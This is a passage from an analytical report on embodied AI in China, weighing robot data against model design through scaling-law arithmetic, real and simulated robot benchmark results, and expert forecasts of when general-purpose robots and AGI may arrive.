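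SenseTime's Wang Xiaogang has a different objection to the usual method, in which researchers choose a robot, collect data from its sensors and train a model for that body. He thinks starting with the robot is a mistake. *SenseTime Co-founder Calls for a Human-Centred Reset of Embodied AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he would instead record people cooking, cleaning and handling objects, using cameras and motion, force and touch sensors. Engineers would use this data to train a world model of how objects behave, then connect the model to different robots.

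He says that different machines can't share one brain, but also that "the intelligence should be in the world model, not in a specific robot". These statements are compatible if robots share knowledge of the world but each has its own controller. His proposal changes both the design and the data, so its success would not necessarily show which change had helped.

### How a better design saves data

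The power law for training error, E(N) = L + k · N^(−α), also shows how data and design can both limit robots. Here, E is the failure rate and N is the amount of training data in thousands of hours. A better design could lower the floor L, lower k or raise α. These invented numbers show how much data four designs would need to get the failure rate down to 10%:

| Design | L | k | α | Data needed |
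| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 625,000 hours |
| Half the failures at every amount of data | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 39,000 hours |
| Faster improvement | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25,000 hours |
| Original, with a floor | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.25 | No amount is enough |

Halving k cuts the data requirement by a factor of 2^(1/α), which is 16 here. The more slowly a model improves with extra data, the more a better design reduces the data needed. If the floor L is above the target, only a new design can help. Wang Xingxing would clearly be right if VLAs had a floor that high, but he could also be right without one if a better design cut the data requirement from an impractical amount to a practical one.

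### Why the hundredth kitchen teaches more than the hundredth hour

The formula treats every hour as equally useful, which is unrealistic. *Physical AI* points out that robot recordings are so similar to one another that much of a dataset behaves like repeated data. Suppose a robot has to estimate some quantity that varies between kitchens, such as the height of a worktop, from K recordings in each of M kitchens. The expected squared error of its average is

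σ²_kitchen/M + σ²_recording/(MK)

The first term comes from differences between kitchens, and the second from differences between recordings in the same kitchen. More recordings per kitchen shrink only the second term. If both variances are 1, then 200 recordings in each of eight kitchens give an error of about 0.126. Spreading the same 1,600 recordings over 32 kitchens reduces it to about 0.032, while doubling the recordings in the original eight would barely reduce it. Training a robot involves more than estimating an average, but the same reasoning applies.

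An experiment on real robots had much the same result. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), researchers from Tsinghua and two institutes in Shanghai used handheld grippers to collect more than 40,000 demonstrations, mainly of pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. In the main experiment, they trained on demonstrations from up to 32 places, each with a different object, and tested the robot in eight new places with two new objects in each. Human testers scored each stage of the task, for a total between 0 and 1.

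The gap between the robot's score and a perfect 1 shrank roughly as a power law as the number of places and objects rose, but it did not follow a clear power law in the number of demonstrations. Performance stopped improving at about 400 demonstrations with eight places and about 1,600 with 32, or about 50 per place in both cases. Collecting data this way, four people gathered enough in one afternoon to train a robot to fold towels and unplug chargers in new places, with success rates of 87.5% and 90%, respectively.

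This is good evidence against measuring robot data only in hours, but each robot model in the study learned only one task. The power law also implies that the last improvements require training in many more places. The mouse-placing robot scored about 0.93 after training in 32 places, and the researchers estimated that it would need 1,191 to reach 0.99.

Dong Le, an executive at Zhu's institute, BIGAI, told Gasgoo that no amount of data is meaningful if the model only repeats scenes it has already seen. Varied data also has to be consistent enough to train on. Liu Dong, who runs XYZ Embodied AI, said his company first mixed more than 200,000 pieces of data from over 20 brands of robot and got an unusable "mess". Training became feasible only when the company converted camera angles and joint information into one format, a step that changed neither the amount of data nor the model.

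### What larger experiments have found

Wu and colleagues trained LingBot-VLA on between 3,000 and 20,000 hours of teleoperation data from nine kinds of two-armed robot. Success on 25 test tasks kept rising as the data grew, with no sign of levelling off. This supports Lang, though the researchers plot the results without fitting an exponent to them.

Success rates were low on a benchmark of 100 tabletop tasks. After 130 demonstrations of each task, the best version of LingBot-VLA succeeded in 16.9% of trials and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 in 13.0%. One design change, adding depth information, made little difference. It raised LingBot-VLA's average success rate from 16.2% to 16.9% but lowered the rate on two of the four robots.

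Xiaomi's experiment is more informative because it varied both the data and the size of the model. The company has more than 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers, but used about 20,000 for this comparison to save computing power. It then gave every model the same further training on robots. The models were tested on putting away shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa in places that were not in their training data.

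| Parameters | Hours of gripper data | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.1 billion | 0 | 26% |
| 5.1 billion | 2,500 | 53% |
| 5.1 billion | 10,000 | 69% |
| 5.1 billion | 20,000 | 75% |
| 2.6 billion | 20,000 | 61% |
| 10.5 billion | 20,000 | 79% |

The 5.1-billion-parameter model failed less often with more data. Its failure rates at 2,500, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of data fit a power law with an exponent (α) of about 0.3. If that curve continued, halving the failure rate would take about ten times as much data. Reaching a 10% failure rate would take around 400,000 hours, and reaching 1% would take around 800 million.

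The second number is too uncertain to use as a forecast. It comes from three data points and four tasks, and it is extremely sensitive to the exponent. It would be about 200 million hours with α at 0.35 and nearly 8 billion with α at 0.25. Xiaomi's data also spans only a factor of eight, whereas some of the language-model trends that *Physical AI* describes span a factor of more than ten million. Still, the calculation suggests that adding more of the same data would be a very slow way to make robots reliable.

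*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* suggests that data is the primary bottleneck, because model size made less difference than data to how accurately the models predicted recorded movements. Still, the larger model needed much less data. On the fitted curve, the 5.1-billion-parameter model would need only about 4,600 hours of data to match what the 2.6-billion-parameter model achieved with 20,000. The tests on real robots also support the paper's conclusion less well, since eight times as much data raised the success rate by 22 percentage points, while a model four times as large raised it by 18.

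This difference partly supports Luo's warning about recorded data. The Tsinghua researchers also found that a model's error on recorded movements often did not match its performance on a real robot. But Luo may overstate the problem, since Xiaomi's models with lower error on the recordings generally performed better in the real world.

The results are also hard to reconcile with Yao's estimate of 100 million hours. Xiaomi's model reached 75% with about 20,000 hours of gripper data and at most 10,000 hours of further training. Yao presumably means a much wider range of tasks, and Xiaomi's further training included the four tasks tested, though not the places where they were tested. But if the range of tasks explains the difference, an estimate is useful only if it specifies how many tasks it covers.

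The American company Generalist AI has reported a similar trend on a larger scale. According to *Physical AI*, the company used more than 270,000 hours of real manipulation data and found that prediction error fell as a power law. Small models, however, stopped improving even with more data. These results come from a company blog without peer review and measure prediction error rather than completed tasks.

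### When better design means borrowed data

Starting with models already trained on other data has reduced the need for robot data the most. In the Tsinghua experiment, the robot scored 0.90 at pouring water when its vision network had first been trained on ordinary images, but only 0.03 with the same demonstrations and a vision network trained from scratch. Making the vision network larger also helped, but making the part that generates movements larger did not.

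In *ScaleVLA* (November 2026), Yu, Liu and colleagues connected a much larger model, the 552-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, to a trainable network that generates movements. With 10 demonstrations, the system succeeded 87.8% of the time. One built on a two-billion-parameter model succeeded 85.6% of the time with 50, so the larger model needed at most a fifth as many demonstrations to do as well. *VLM4VLA* had found no reliable benefit from larger models, but the largest it tested had about 31 billion parameters.

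RoboDojo scores also suggest that a large amount of robot data isn't enough for good performance. Xiaomi's model averaged 20 points out of 100 in July 2026, despite its 100,000 hours of gripper data, while Anthropic's general model Claude Fable 5.2 later scored 64.9%. The comparison is rough because the two companies may not have used the same scoring.

These results support Wang Xingxing's claim that a better model can need much less robot data. But they don't show that the VLA is a bad design, since ScaleVLA is a VLA. They also make it harder to separate the effects of data and design, because DeepSeek's model learned from an enormous amount of material unrelated to robots. A good model can use such plentiful data to make up for some of the shortage of robot data.

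Together, the experiments suggest that both data and models limit robots. Lang is right that more real-world data still helps, and varied data helps most. But adding data improves results so slowly that much of the progress from 75% to 99% will probably have to come from better models. There is less evidence for Wang's more specific bet that these models will be based on video.

### Are VLAs and world models converging?

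World models improve predictably. *RoboJEPA* (2026) fitted curves to the errors of models with up to 2 billion parameters and used them to predict the errors of models with 4 billion and 8 billion. An ordinary power law did reasonably well, but one whose exponent changes with computing power was two to three times as accurate. This makes it easier to plan a larger world model, but a model that is better at predicting what will happen next does not necessarily control a robot better.

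Direct comparisons don't consistently favor either vision-language-action models (VLAs) or what Xiaomi calls "world-action models", which predict future scenes to help generate movements. On RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, the world-action model Cosmos Policy scored 67.1% and the VLA π0.5 scored 62.1%. On RoboDojo, π0.5 averaged 11.4 points and X-WAM, another world-action model, averaged 7.7. Xiaomi's own VLA beat all three, but the models differ in training data as well as design, so these results don't isolate the effect of design.

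Developers are also combining VLAs with world models. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) describes LingBot-VLA 2.0, which learns to predict the future as an extra task. Its training data includes 50,000 hours from robots and 10,000 hours of egocentric human video. Luo expects the breakthrough to come from combining a VLA, which interprets language and plans a long task, with a world model, which makes the physical movements precise. He says a world model can't yet break a task such as boiling an egg into all its steps.

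Some of the apparent agreement comes only from defining "VLA" broadly. Chen Jianyu, who founded the humanoid maker Robotera, said in Huanqiu's *对话星动纪元陈建宇* (2025) that any robot that sees, uses language and acts in the physical world counts as a VLA. By that definition, world models are a development within the VLA approach, and Wang Xingxing's preferred alternative could be a VLA too.

A better test would start with one general model and one collection of robot data. Researchers would build an ordinary vision-language-action (VLA) model, a second version that also learns to predict future scenes, and a third that compares predicted outcomes before each movement. They would train all three on increasing amounts of data from a growing number of places, and test them on real robots.

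| Result | Whose view it would support |
| --- | --- |
| A version that predicts needs far less data, or keeps improving after the ordinary VLA stops | Wang Xingxing |
| All three perform about equally well and improve a great deal with more data | Lang Xianpeng |
| Replacing most of the robot data with human recordings makes little difference, on several kinds of robot | Wang Xiaogang |
| Robots at work need less new data at each new site | Luo Jianlan |

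The last result would have to come from robots doing real jobs. *Teach and Grow* notes that existing scaling laws mostly describe training before deployment, or extra computation during a single attempt. They don't measure how a working robot turns experience into lasting skills. To test Luo's prediction, AgiBot could report how many hours of new data its robots needed in the first, twentieth and hundredth shops.

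## What robots can do now and when Chinese experts expect general-purpose ones

Most of today's industrial robots follow a script or are controlled by a person, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Their success is therefore little evidence that a robot could work in unfamiliar places, as a general-purpose robot would have to. The same goes for the stage routines that have made Chinese humanoids famous.

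### Kung fu and a glass of water

Unitree's G1 humanoids performed synchronised martial arts with swords and nunchucks at China's televised Spring Festival Gala in 2026. But Yolanda Xie, Unitree's marketing manager, said in CNA's *China’s robot ambitions dazzle on stage, but real-world challenges remain* that today's humanoids still have difficulty fetching a glass of water or cleaning a room.

Engineers choose every movement of a stage routine in advance and rehearse it until it works. The robot has to keep its balance, which is difficult, but it doesn't have to find anything, decide what to do next or notice whether it has succeeded.

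In autumn 2026, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the G1, fitted with grippers, on five tasks that combine walking with handling objects. The AI models that controlled it had trained on 100 demonstrations of each task. No model completed any task even once. Their average progress scores, which give credit for partly finished tasks, ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%.

### Tests on real robots

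The G1 trials were part of the broadest independent test so far. Between 17 September and 28 October, Nguyen and colleagues tested eight AI systems on four kinds of robot in places such as offices, homes, food courts and factories. Five were vision-language-action models (VLAs), and the other three were the general models GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

In the main part of the test, an evaluator made up a task using whatever objects were nearby and wrote an instruction. Two systems then attempted it, one after the other, on the same robot with the same starting arrangement. Neither had trained on the task, and the evaluator didn't know which was which. The researchers ran 5,699 of these comparisons at 124 sites.

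The tasks fell into six categories, such as stacking, opening and closing things, and handling soft materials. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category. On tasks that evaluators rated from 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, the systems together succeeded 30.7% of the time, but on tasks rated 9 or 10 they succeeded only 0.4% of the time. The 13% figure would therefore have been higher if the evaluators had chosen easier tasks.

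The general models did surprisingly well against the VLAs. In 901 direct contests, the general model got further 394 times and the VLA 265 times, with the rest tied. The lead came from Opus 5.5 and Astra, while Grok 4.7 did worse than the VLAs it faced.

Robots did much better at tasks they had been trained on. After training on 100 demonstrations of each task, the best VLA succeeded in 82.4% of attempts on a cheap single arm, 84.0% on a research-grade arm and 93.6% on a two-armed robot. The demonstrations came from the same robot in the same place as the test, so these results show how well a robot can learn a particular task, but not whether it could do that task elsewhere.

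| Test | Date | Tasks and attempts | Best success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboChallenge, separate training for each task | October 2025 | 30 tabletop tasks, 10 attempts at each | About 43% |
| RoboChallenge, one model per robot for all its tasks | June 2026 | The same 30 tasks | 45% |
| RoboDojo, real robots | July 2026 | 18 tasks, 10 attempts at each | 12.8% |
| RoboColosseum, tasks without specific training | September–October 2026 | 5,699 comparisons, each on a new task | 13% at most in any category |
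| RoboColosseum, after 100 demonstrations | September–October 2026 | 5 tasks per robot, 25 attempts at each | 82–94% on arms, 0% on the humanoid |

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested ten robot models on 18 difficult tasks, including inserting a charger, hanging up mugs and taking Lego apart. The best model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded in 23 of 180 attempts. On one of the robots, it stacked bowls six times out of ten but never inserted the charger.

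Skilled people who controlled the same robots remotely succeeded every time. The arms and grippers were therefore good enough for all 18 tasks, and the robots mainly lacked the ability to control them, although the people may also have had a better view than the robots' cameras provided. The result supports the claim Spirit AI co-founder Gao Yang made to Reuters (via Arab News) that the "brain" is the weakest link in robotics.

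Scores on RoboDojo's simulated version have risen very quickly. In July, the best robot model succeeded 8.8% of the time, and people 76.0%. In October, *HexaShell* (2026) reported a success rate of 69.9% for general AI agents that control the robot by writing code, and 85.0% when the agents also had a set of skills. Its 1,260 trials didn't follow the official procedure exactly, so the comparison is approximate.

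The real-robot scores from July may therefore be out of date too. But Nguyen and colleagues tested two of the strongest general models on real robots that autumn, and both failed at most tasks. Better software for connecting the models to robots might help, as better software helped Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

### Progress on RoboChallenge

RoboChallenge allows comparison over a longer period. Its 30 tabletop tasks include folding a dishcloth, watering a plant and plugging in a network cable. When *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced them in October 2025, π0.5 succeeded about 43% of the time when trained separately for each task, but only 17.7% of the time when a single version had to do all of a robot's tasks.

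By January 2026, the Chinese model Spirit v1.5 had scored 50.33% on a global embodied intelligence benchmark, the only score above 50%, according to Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026). In June, *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) reported a score of 45% for an Alibaba model that used the same version for all of a robot's tasks.

The rise from 17.7% to 45% in eight months is good evidence of progress, although some of the gain may come from more training on the test tasks. The 2025 version trained on about 50 demonstrations of each task, whereas RoboChallenge supplies up to 1,000. Since every entrant can train on those 30 tasks, even a perfect score would not show that a robot could work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

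Success on RoboChallenge has also been a poor predictor of success elsewhere. Spirit v1.5 succeeded once in 180 attempts on RoboDojo's real robots. DM0, which scored 37% on RoboChallenge with one version per robot, didn't succeed at all. The RoboDojo researchers trained the models themselves, so the models' developers might have got better results. But a general-purpose robot shouldn't need its developer to prepare it for every new set of tasks.

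Real-robot scores are also easy to distort. Yakefu and colleagues saw success rates vary between 0% and 100% with the same model, task and objects. People testing their own models learned where the robot was more likely to pick up an object, and put it there in later attempts. RoboChallenge now shows testers a faint reference image over the live camera view so they can put everything in the same place for each model.

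This is a reason to be sceptical of promotional videos, where a company can choose the object, its position and the best attempt. But RoboChallenge entrants run their models on their own computers, so the organisers can't be sure which model is controlling the robot, or even that a person isn't steering it.

A newer test, Robots' Last Exam, opened to the public on 28 November with ten workplace scenes, including making milk tea, making coffee and working as a cashier. The headline of Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that both Fable and Astra scored zero for physical manipulation. A zero is hard to interpret on its own, because a robot can do most steps of a task correctly and still fail to complete it.

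### Why 90% per step is not enough

Suppose that a task has n steps, and that the robot succeeds at each with probability p regardless of what happened before. The chance that it completes the whole task is

P = pⁿ

A robot with a 90% chance of success at each step of a ten-step task would complete the whole task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To complete it 80% of the time, the robot would need a 97.8% chance of success at each step.

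| Success at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 4% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

The steps in a real task aren't independent. If a robot fails only in badly lit kitchens, its failures will fall in the same tasks, so it will complete more tasks overall than the formula predicts. But a clumsy first step can make the next one harder, which has the opposite effect.

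The formula also assumes that the robot cannot retry a failed step. If it could detect each failure and retry once with the same 90% chance of success, it would complete 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the steps and finish the ten-step task about 90% of the time. The retry would therefore help as much as cutting the failure rate per step from 10% to 1%.

Current robot models often continue with a task after a step has failed. In one of RoboDojo's simulated tasks, a robot has to pass a key from one hand to the other and put it in a lock. Chen and colleagues saw many models fail to pass the key or line it up, then try to insert it anyway.

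### What companies report from workplaces and laboratories

Factories avoid much of this problem by giving a robot one short job in a fixed place. The battery maker CATL says that Spirit AI's robots connect flexible wires during battery-pack tests with a success rate above 99%, according to Arab News. CATL is the customer, so its figure is more convincing than a robot maker's own claim, but nobody independent has confirmed it.

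Even a 99% success rate may leave a person with work to do, because if a shift involves 1,000 connections, about ten will fail. The success rate also doesn't measure productivity. A robot that works at half a person's speed does half as much in a shift, although it might make up for this by working through the night.

Ant Group's Robbyant says its robots handle orders in two Shanghai pharmacies, where staff check the medicines before handing them over. This is a sensible use of imperfect robots because checking a box is quicker than fetching it, but it doesn't show that the robots could run a pharmacy alone.

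A robotics contest in June suggests how hard industrial work remains for robots. Zhidongxi's *ICRA真机挑战赛唯一满分，一支中国具身新团队浮出水面* (2026) reports that 48 teams took part, and that the on-site tasks included turning metal parts the right way, loading bottles and sorting parcels. Only one team got full marks in a real-robot task, which was loading with a humanoid. Its system was for that job, and falls far short of a machine that could do all three.

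Developers' most ambitious claims are about how quickly robots can learn. Generalist AI says its GEN-1.5 model completed around 60% of simple tasks after watching a 3- to 12-second demonstration. China's X Square has published research in which robots learn to handle objects from a single video of a person, without the model being retrained for each task.

If these results hold up in independent tests, robots could need far less data for each new job. The robots in RoboColosseum needed 100 demonstrations to become fairly reliable. But a 60% success rate is still low for work that combines several tasks. A robot with a 60% chance of completing each of five simple tasks would complete all five only about 8% of the time.

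JoyIn Technology, another Chinese developer, described a robot that kept failing to put headphones in a cupboard it couldn't reach. After engineers showed it videos of people doing the task, the robot pushed a box towards the cupboard and tried to step onto it. This is a sign of flexible behaviour, but it is one story from the developer, and the robot may not have managed to climb onto the box.

### Forecasts for robots

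In March 2026, Robotera's founder Chen Jianyu and several other speakers at the Boao Forum, a conference in southern China, discussed when humanoids would reach their "ChatGPT moment" and reliably follow instructions in unfamiliar places. Liu reported estimates ranging from two to ten years. The table compares these with more recent forecasts.

| Speaker | Date | Milestone | Years away | Implied date |
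| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang Xiaogang, SenseTime and Ace Robotics | March 2026 | "ChatGPT moment", if the industry collects enough data | Possibly 2 | 2028 |
| Chen Jianyu, Robotera | March 2026 | "Meaningful progress" towards it | 5–10 | 2031–2036 |
| Shao Hao, Vivo | March 2026 | "ChatGPT moment" | About 10 | About 2036 |
| Zhang Yaqin, Tsinghua University | June 2026 | ChatGPT-style breakthrough for physical AI | About 5 | About 2031 |
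| Experts at the World Robot Conference | August 2026 | Large-scale deployment | 3–8, depending on the use | 2029–2034 |
| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | Autumn 2026 | "ChatGPT moment", if OpenAI releases GPT-7 in 2027 | About 1 | 2027 |

These forecasts don't all concern the same event. Zhang Yaqin's covers cars and drones as well as robots. He told Ge that self-driving would be the first commercial use of physical AI, and that the complexity of homes would hold back household robots. The Chinese experts agree more about factories than about homes. The Boao speakers agreed that humanoids could spread in industry before any general breakthrough.

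Large-scale deployment could therefore come before general-purpose robots. A factory owner can buy 1,000 robots that all do the same job and never have to work in an unfamiliar room. Shen Dou, who runs Baidu's cloud business, said homes might be the "final step" for embodied AI and wasn't sure that robots would reach them within ten years.

According to Arab News, the robotics consultant Georg Stieler thinks optimists may be right about when a model will first handle a broad range of unfamiliar tasks in demonstrations, but he would "add years, not months" to get to the point where a customer can count on it.

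### Is embodied AI five years behind?

In August 2026, Zhang Jianzhong, who runs the chip company Moore Threads, told the World Robot Conference in Beijing that foundation models for embodied AI are "at least five years behind" language models. He was comparing their size and computing needs, according to Yicai's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026). Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) have about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while language models passed 100 billion parameters years ago. Many teams can train a VLA with a few dozen GPUs, the chips used for most AI.

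The comparison is roughly right about size. OpenAI's GPT-3, a leading language model in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a typical VLA has in 2026.

Zhang's five years is a lag behind language models, so general-purpose robots aren't necessarily five years away. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If robots followed the same path exactly five years later, their equivalent would arrive in November 2027, and they would reach the level of today's language models in 2031. Both dates could be later, because Zhang said "at least" five years. There is also no particular reason to expect robots to follow the same path at the same speed.

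Developers can close the gap in size almost at once by building on an existing language model, as ScaleVLA did with one of DeepSeek's. But size alone isn't enough. Astra and Opus 5.5 presumably have many more than 7 billion parameters, and both failed most of the tasks in RoboColosseum.

A small model may also be a practical choice rather than a sign of immaturity, because a robot has to react quickly with limited onboard computing power.

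Zhang himself considers the shortage of physical data an even greater challenge than model size. A lag in data makes it no easier to predict when general-purpose robots will arrive, because developers might catch up quickly if a cheap way of collecting data worked, but the lag could grow if none did.

He also expects the next major breakthroughs to require clusters of thousands or tens of thousands of GPUs. His company, Moore Threads, makes GPUs and would benefit if robot developers believed him.

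### What the forecasts assume

Experts disagree about dates largely because they disagree about what holds robots back. Wang Xiaogang thinks the breakthrough depends on reaching his target of hundreds of millions of hours of interaction data. He expected the industry's total to rise from about 100,000 hours in March 2026 to 10 million by 2027 and then grow quickly, so it might reach his target within two years.

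Going from 100,000 hours to even 100 million in two years means doubling the total about every two and a half months. This is very unlikely for recordings of remotely controlled robots, since China's training centres probably produce a few million hours a year at most. It is more plausible for recordings of people, since Maniformer alone claims to have over a million hours. Wang's forecast therefore depends mainly on whether recordings of people can replace most robot data, and whether his total will be enough.

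Shao accepts that data matters but doubts the industry has found a cheap way to get it. He points out that deep learning took off in 2012 and ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and he attributes ChatGPT's success largely to a cheap source of vast amounts of data. He thinks robotics still needs time to build an equivalent.

The date his ten-year comparison gives depends on the starting year. If robotics reached its "2012" in March 2026, the breakthrough would come in 2036. But Google DeepMind introduced RT-2, an early VLA, in 2023, and starting there gives 2033. The history of one technology is a weak basis for either date, though Shao's reason for caution doesn't depend on the comparison.

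Chen Jianyu gives a different reason for his estimate of five to ten years. He thinks models don't generalise well enough to perform consistently in different environments. The RoboColosseum results support his view, since the same kinds of model that often succeeded at jobs they had practised rarely succeeded at new ones. More varied data might fix this, so both his explanation and Wang Xiaogang's could be right.

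Gordon Cheng, a roboticist at the Technical University of Munich, also spoke at the World Robot Conference. He thinks robots may not need huge amounts of data if they learn what people are trying to achieve instead of copying each movement. His team has taught robots to handle objects by having them watch people play with exercise balls. If this approach works broadly, neither Wang's data target nor Zhang Jianzhong's clusters of chips would be a good way to predict when general-purpose robots will arrive.

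All the company speakers have something to gain. A short forecast makes Wang Xiaogang's two companies, SenseTime and Ace Robotics, more attractive to investors. Chen Jianyu, who sells humanoids, gives a longer forecast, but he also says that existing models can already learn certain important factory jobs. That gives customers a reason to buy his robots now, so his forecast is not clearly against his interests and doesn't deserve extra trust on that basis. Shao leads robotics research at a phone maker that is less dependent on humanoids, and Zhang Yaqin, an academic, has the least obvious stake in a particular date.

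### Wang Xingxing's test for the breakthrough

Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, has given the earliest date and the clearest test. He says the "ChatGPT moment" will come when robots can complete 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar environments from spoken instructions. According to Arab News, he said in autumn 2026 that Unitree had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 on robots with encouraging results, and that GPT-7 could bring the breakthrough if it came out in 2027.

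This fits his view that robots need better models more than they need more data. Unitree makes robot bodies, so it would also benefit if another company's general model could supply most of the intelligence. It could then sell more useful robots without building the best model itself, though it has about 30 researchers working on AI that predicts how objects behave.

Robots are still some way from Wang's threshold. RoboColosseum's main test is close to what he describes, with written instructions for new tasks in many ordinary places. The best result in any category was 13%. Even on the easiest tasks, the systems succeeded less than a third of the time on average, though the best system probably did better than that. A fair test of Wang's threshold would also have to specify which tasks count, because 80% would be much easier to reach if most of them were simple, such as putting a cup on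 a tray.

Results in simulation give his forecast some support. The best RoboDojo score rose from under 10% in July to at least about 70% in October, and a similar jump on real robots could meet his threshold in 2027. But simulators leave out much of what makes real objects hard to handle, and the autumn tests on real robots showed no such jump.

None of the dates in the table has passed yet. Wang Xingxing's forecast also depends on OpenAI releasing GPT-7 in 2027, so if that doesn't happen, a year without a breakthrough won't show that he was wrong. If it does happen, researchers could test the forecast by connecting the model to several kinds of robot, taking them to homes and shops that nobody has prepared, and counting how many ordinary requests they complete.

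Even a robot that passed would fail at one task in five in the places where it worked well. People could accept that failure rate from an early chatbot, since they could ignore a bad answer or ask again, but they would be less willing to accept a robot that dropped one plate in five.

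## How a physical requirement changes an AGI forecast

The late arrival of general-purpose robots could delay AGI by many years or not at all, depending on whether AGI requires them. If it doesn't, as DeepSeek assumes in its plans, AGI arrives as soon as digital AGI does. If the definition of AGI includes physical work, AGI arrives only once both digital AGI and general-purpose robots exist.

Zhang Bo's view requires another date, E, when machines succeed in learning through a body. If general intelligence depends on that kind of learning, D can't come before E. But E could be much earlier than R. A machine might learn enough from a few robots in a laboratory, or from a simulated body, years before any robot could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen.

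### How the probabilities change

Suppose a forecaster gives D a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and R a 20% chance. (These numbers are invented.) If AGI means digital AGI, its chance is 50%. If AGI requires both and the two dates are independent, its chance is

0.5 × 0.2 = 10%

If general-purpose robots have a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, AGI that requires both digital AGI and such robots has at most a 20% chance of arriving by then. The chance would be exactly 20% only if digital AGI also arrived by 2030 in every future where the robots did.

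The chance of both by 2030 is probably between 10% and 20%, because the two dates are linked. Liang Wenfeng expects a highly intelligent AI to do much of the work of building robots, and better general models could help with both goals. Suppose R has a 35% chance by 2030 if digital AGI has arrived, and a 5% chance if it hasn't. The overall chance of R is still 20%, but the chance of both rises to 17.5%. But if robots and language models compete for the same chips and engineers, success with one makes success with the other less likely, and the chance of both could fall below 10%.

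The view that intelligence must be learned through a body changes the forecast for digital AGI itself. A forecaster who holds this view and gives embodied learning a 10% chance of succeeding by 2030 can't give digital AGI more than a 10% chance by then, because digital AGI would depend on embodied learning.

Someone who is unsure whether this view is right can average over both possibilities. If q is the probability that AGI must learn through a body, and digital AGI has a 50% chance by 2030 if it need not and 10% if it must, then

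P(D by 2030) = (1 − q) × 50% + q × 10%

The forecast is 38% if q is 30%, and 14% if q is 90%. A forecaster can therefore take Zhang Bo's argument seriously without changing their forecast for digital AGI much, unless they are almost convinced.

### How a shortage of data limits the speed-up

Digital AGI might bring R forward by doing robotics research. Suppose robotics needs eight more years at today's pace and digital AGI arrives in three, when five years of work remain. If the AGI doubles the pace, that work takes 2.5 years, and general-purpose robots arrive 5.5 years from now.

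Now suppose that three of the remaining five years are for collecting physical data, which no amount of intelligence can hurry. Only the other two years shrink, so the total is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 years. Even if the AGI did the rest of the work ten times as fast, the total would be 6.2. In general, if robotics needs r years at today's pace, digital AGI arrives after d years, c years of the remaining work can't be hurried and the AGI speeds up the rest by a factor of s, then

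total = d + c + (r − d − c)/s

| Speed-up after digital AGI | Total if the AGI can hurry everything | Total with three years of fixed data collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 years | 8 years |
| Twofold | 5.5 years | 7 years |
| Tenfold | 3.5 years | 6.2 years |
| Unlimited | 3 years | 6 years |

A shortage of robot data would delay AGI more if AGI must learn through a body, because there would be no digital AGI in year three to speed up the remaining work. Robotics would take the full eight years unless weaker AI helped, and digital AGI might not arrive for much of that time either.

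The calculation assumes that the three years of data collection begin only after digital AGI arrives, but China's training centres have already started collecting. If companies could collect all of that data before it arrives, alongside their other work, only two years of work would remain, and doubling the pace would finish it by year four. The fixed period would then apply only to data that nobody can collect, or knows to collect, before the AGI exists.

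### Could simulation or mass deployment remove the floor?

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) predicts that the speed of progress will depend on high-quality training data and on how well engineers combine large models, simulation and an understanding of the physical world. Simulation would help because faster computers can speed it up. If it replaced two of the three years of physical collection, only one of those years would be fixed. Doubling the pace of everything that isn't fixed would then give a total of six years, and a tenfold speed-up would give 4.4 years.

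A digital AGI could presumably also write better simulators than people can. These might reduce physical work to measuring and checking, but somebody would still have to compare the simulators with real materials such as cloth and spilled milk.

Mass deployment would also shorten data collection, because many robots would record at once. If each recorded 1,000 usable hours a year, 100,000 robots would produce 100 million. Supplying that many robots looks feasible. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and could be making around 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, currently limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. Building a new factory in China takes at least six to nine months, and usually ten to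 twelve.

It's harder to see who would buy the robots before they are useful. Denain and Rivière point out that most humanoid purchases so far have been for research or marketing, and their faster scenarios assume that robots can already do most manual work. They expect deployed robots to generate the data for further improvement only after many capable ones are in use. Governments could pay for an earlier fleet, as governments in China already do on a smaller scale, or companies could start with narrow jobs such as sorting parcels.

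More robots also can't shorten every delay. Developers learn what data they need by training a model, watching where it fails and collecting more. Suppose this takes six rounds of three months each. A million robots would provide more data for each round, but the rounds would still have to happen in order, so they would still take 1.5 years. With the other two years of work done at double speed, the total would be 5.5 years, the same as if the AGI had doubled the pace of everything.

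Simulation and mass deployment would therefore probably shorten the minimum delay a lot, but not to zero. A fixed three years seems pessimistic for an AGI with a large budget and plenty of robots, though it might be realistic if the robots had to cover their own costs from the start.

### Metaculus' two dates

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has separate questions about when "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system" will arrive. Between July and late October 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved from August 2028 to 3 September 2027, and the median for the first general AI system moved from October 2032 to 8 November 2030.

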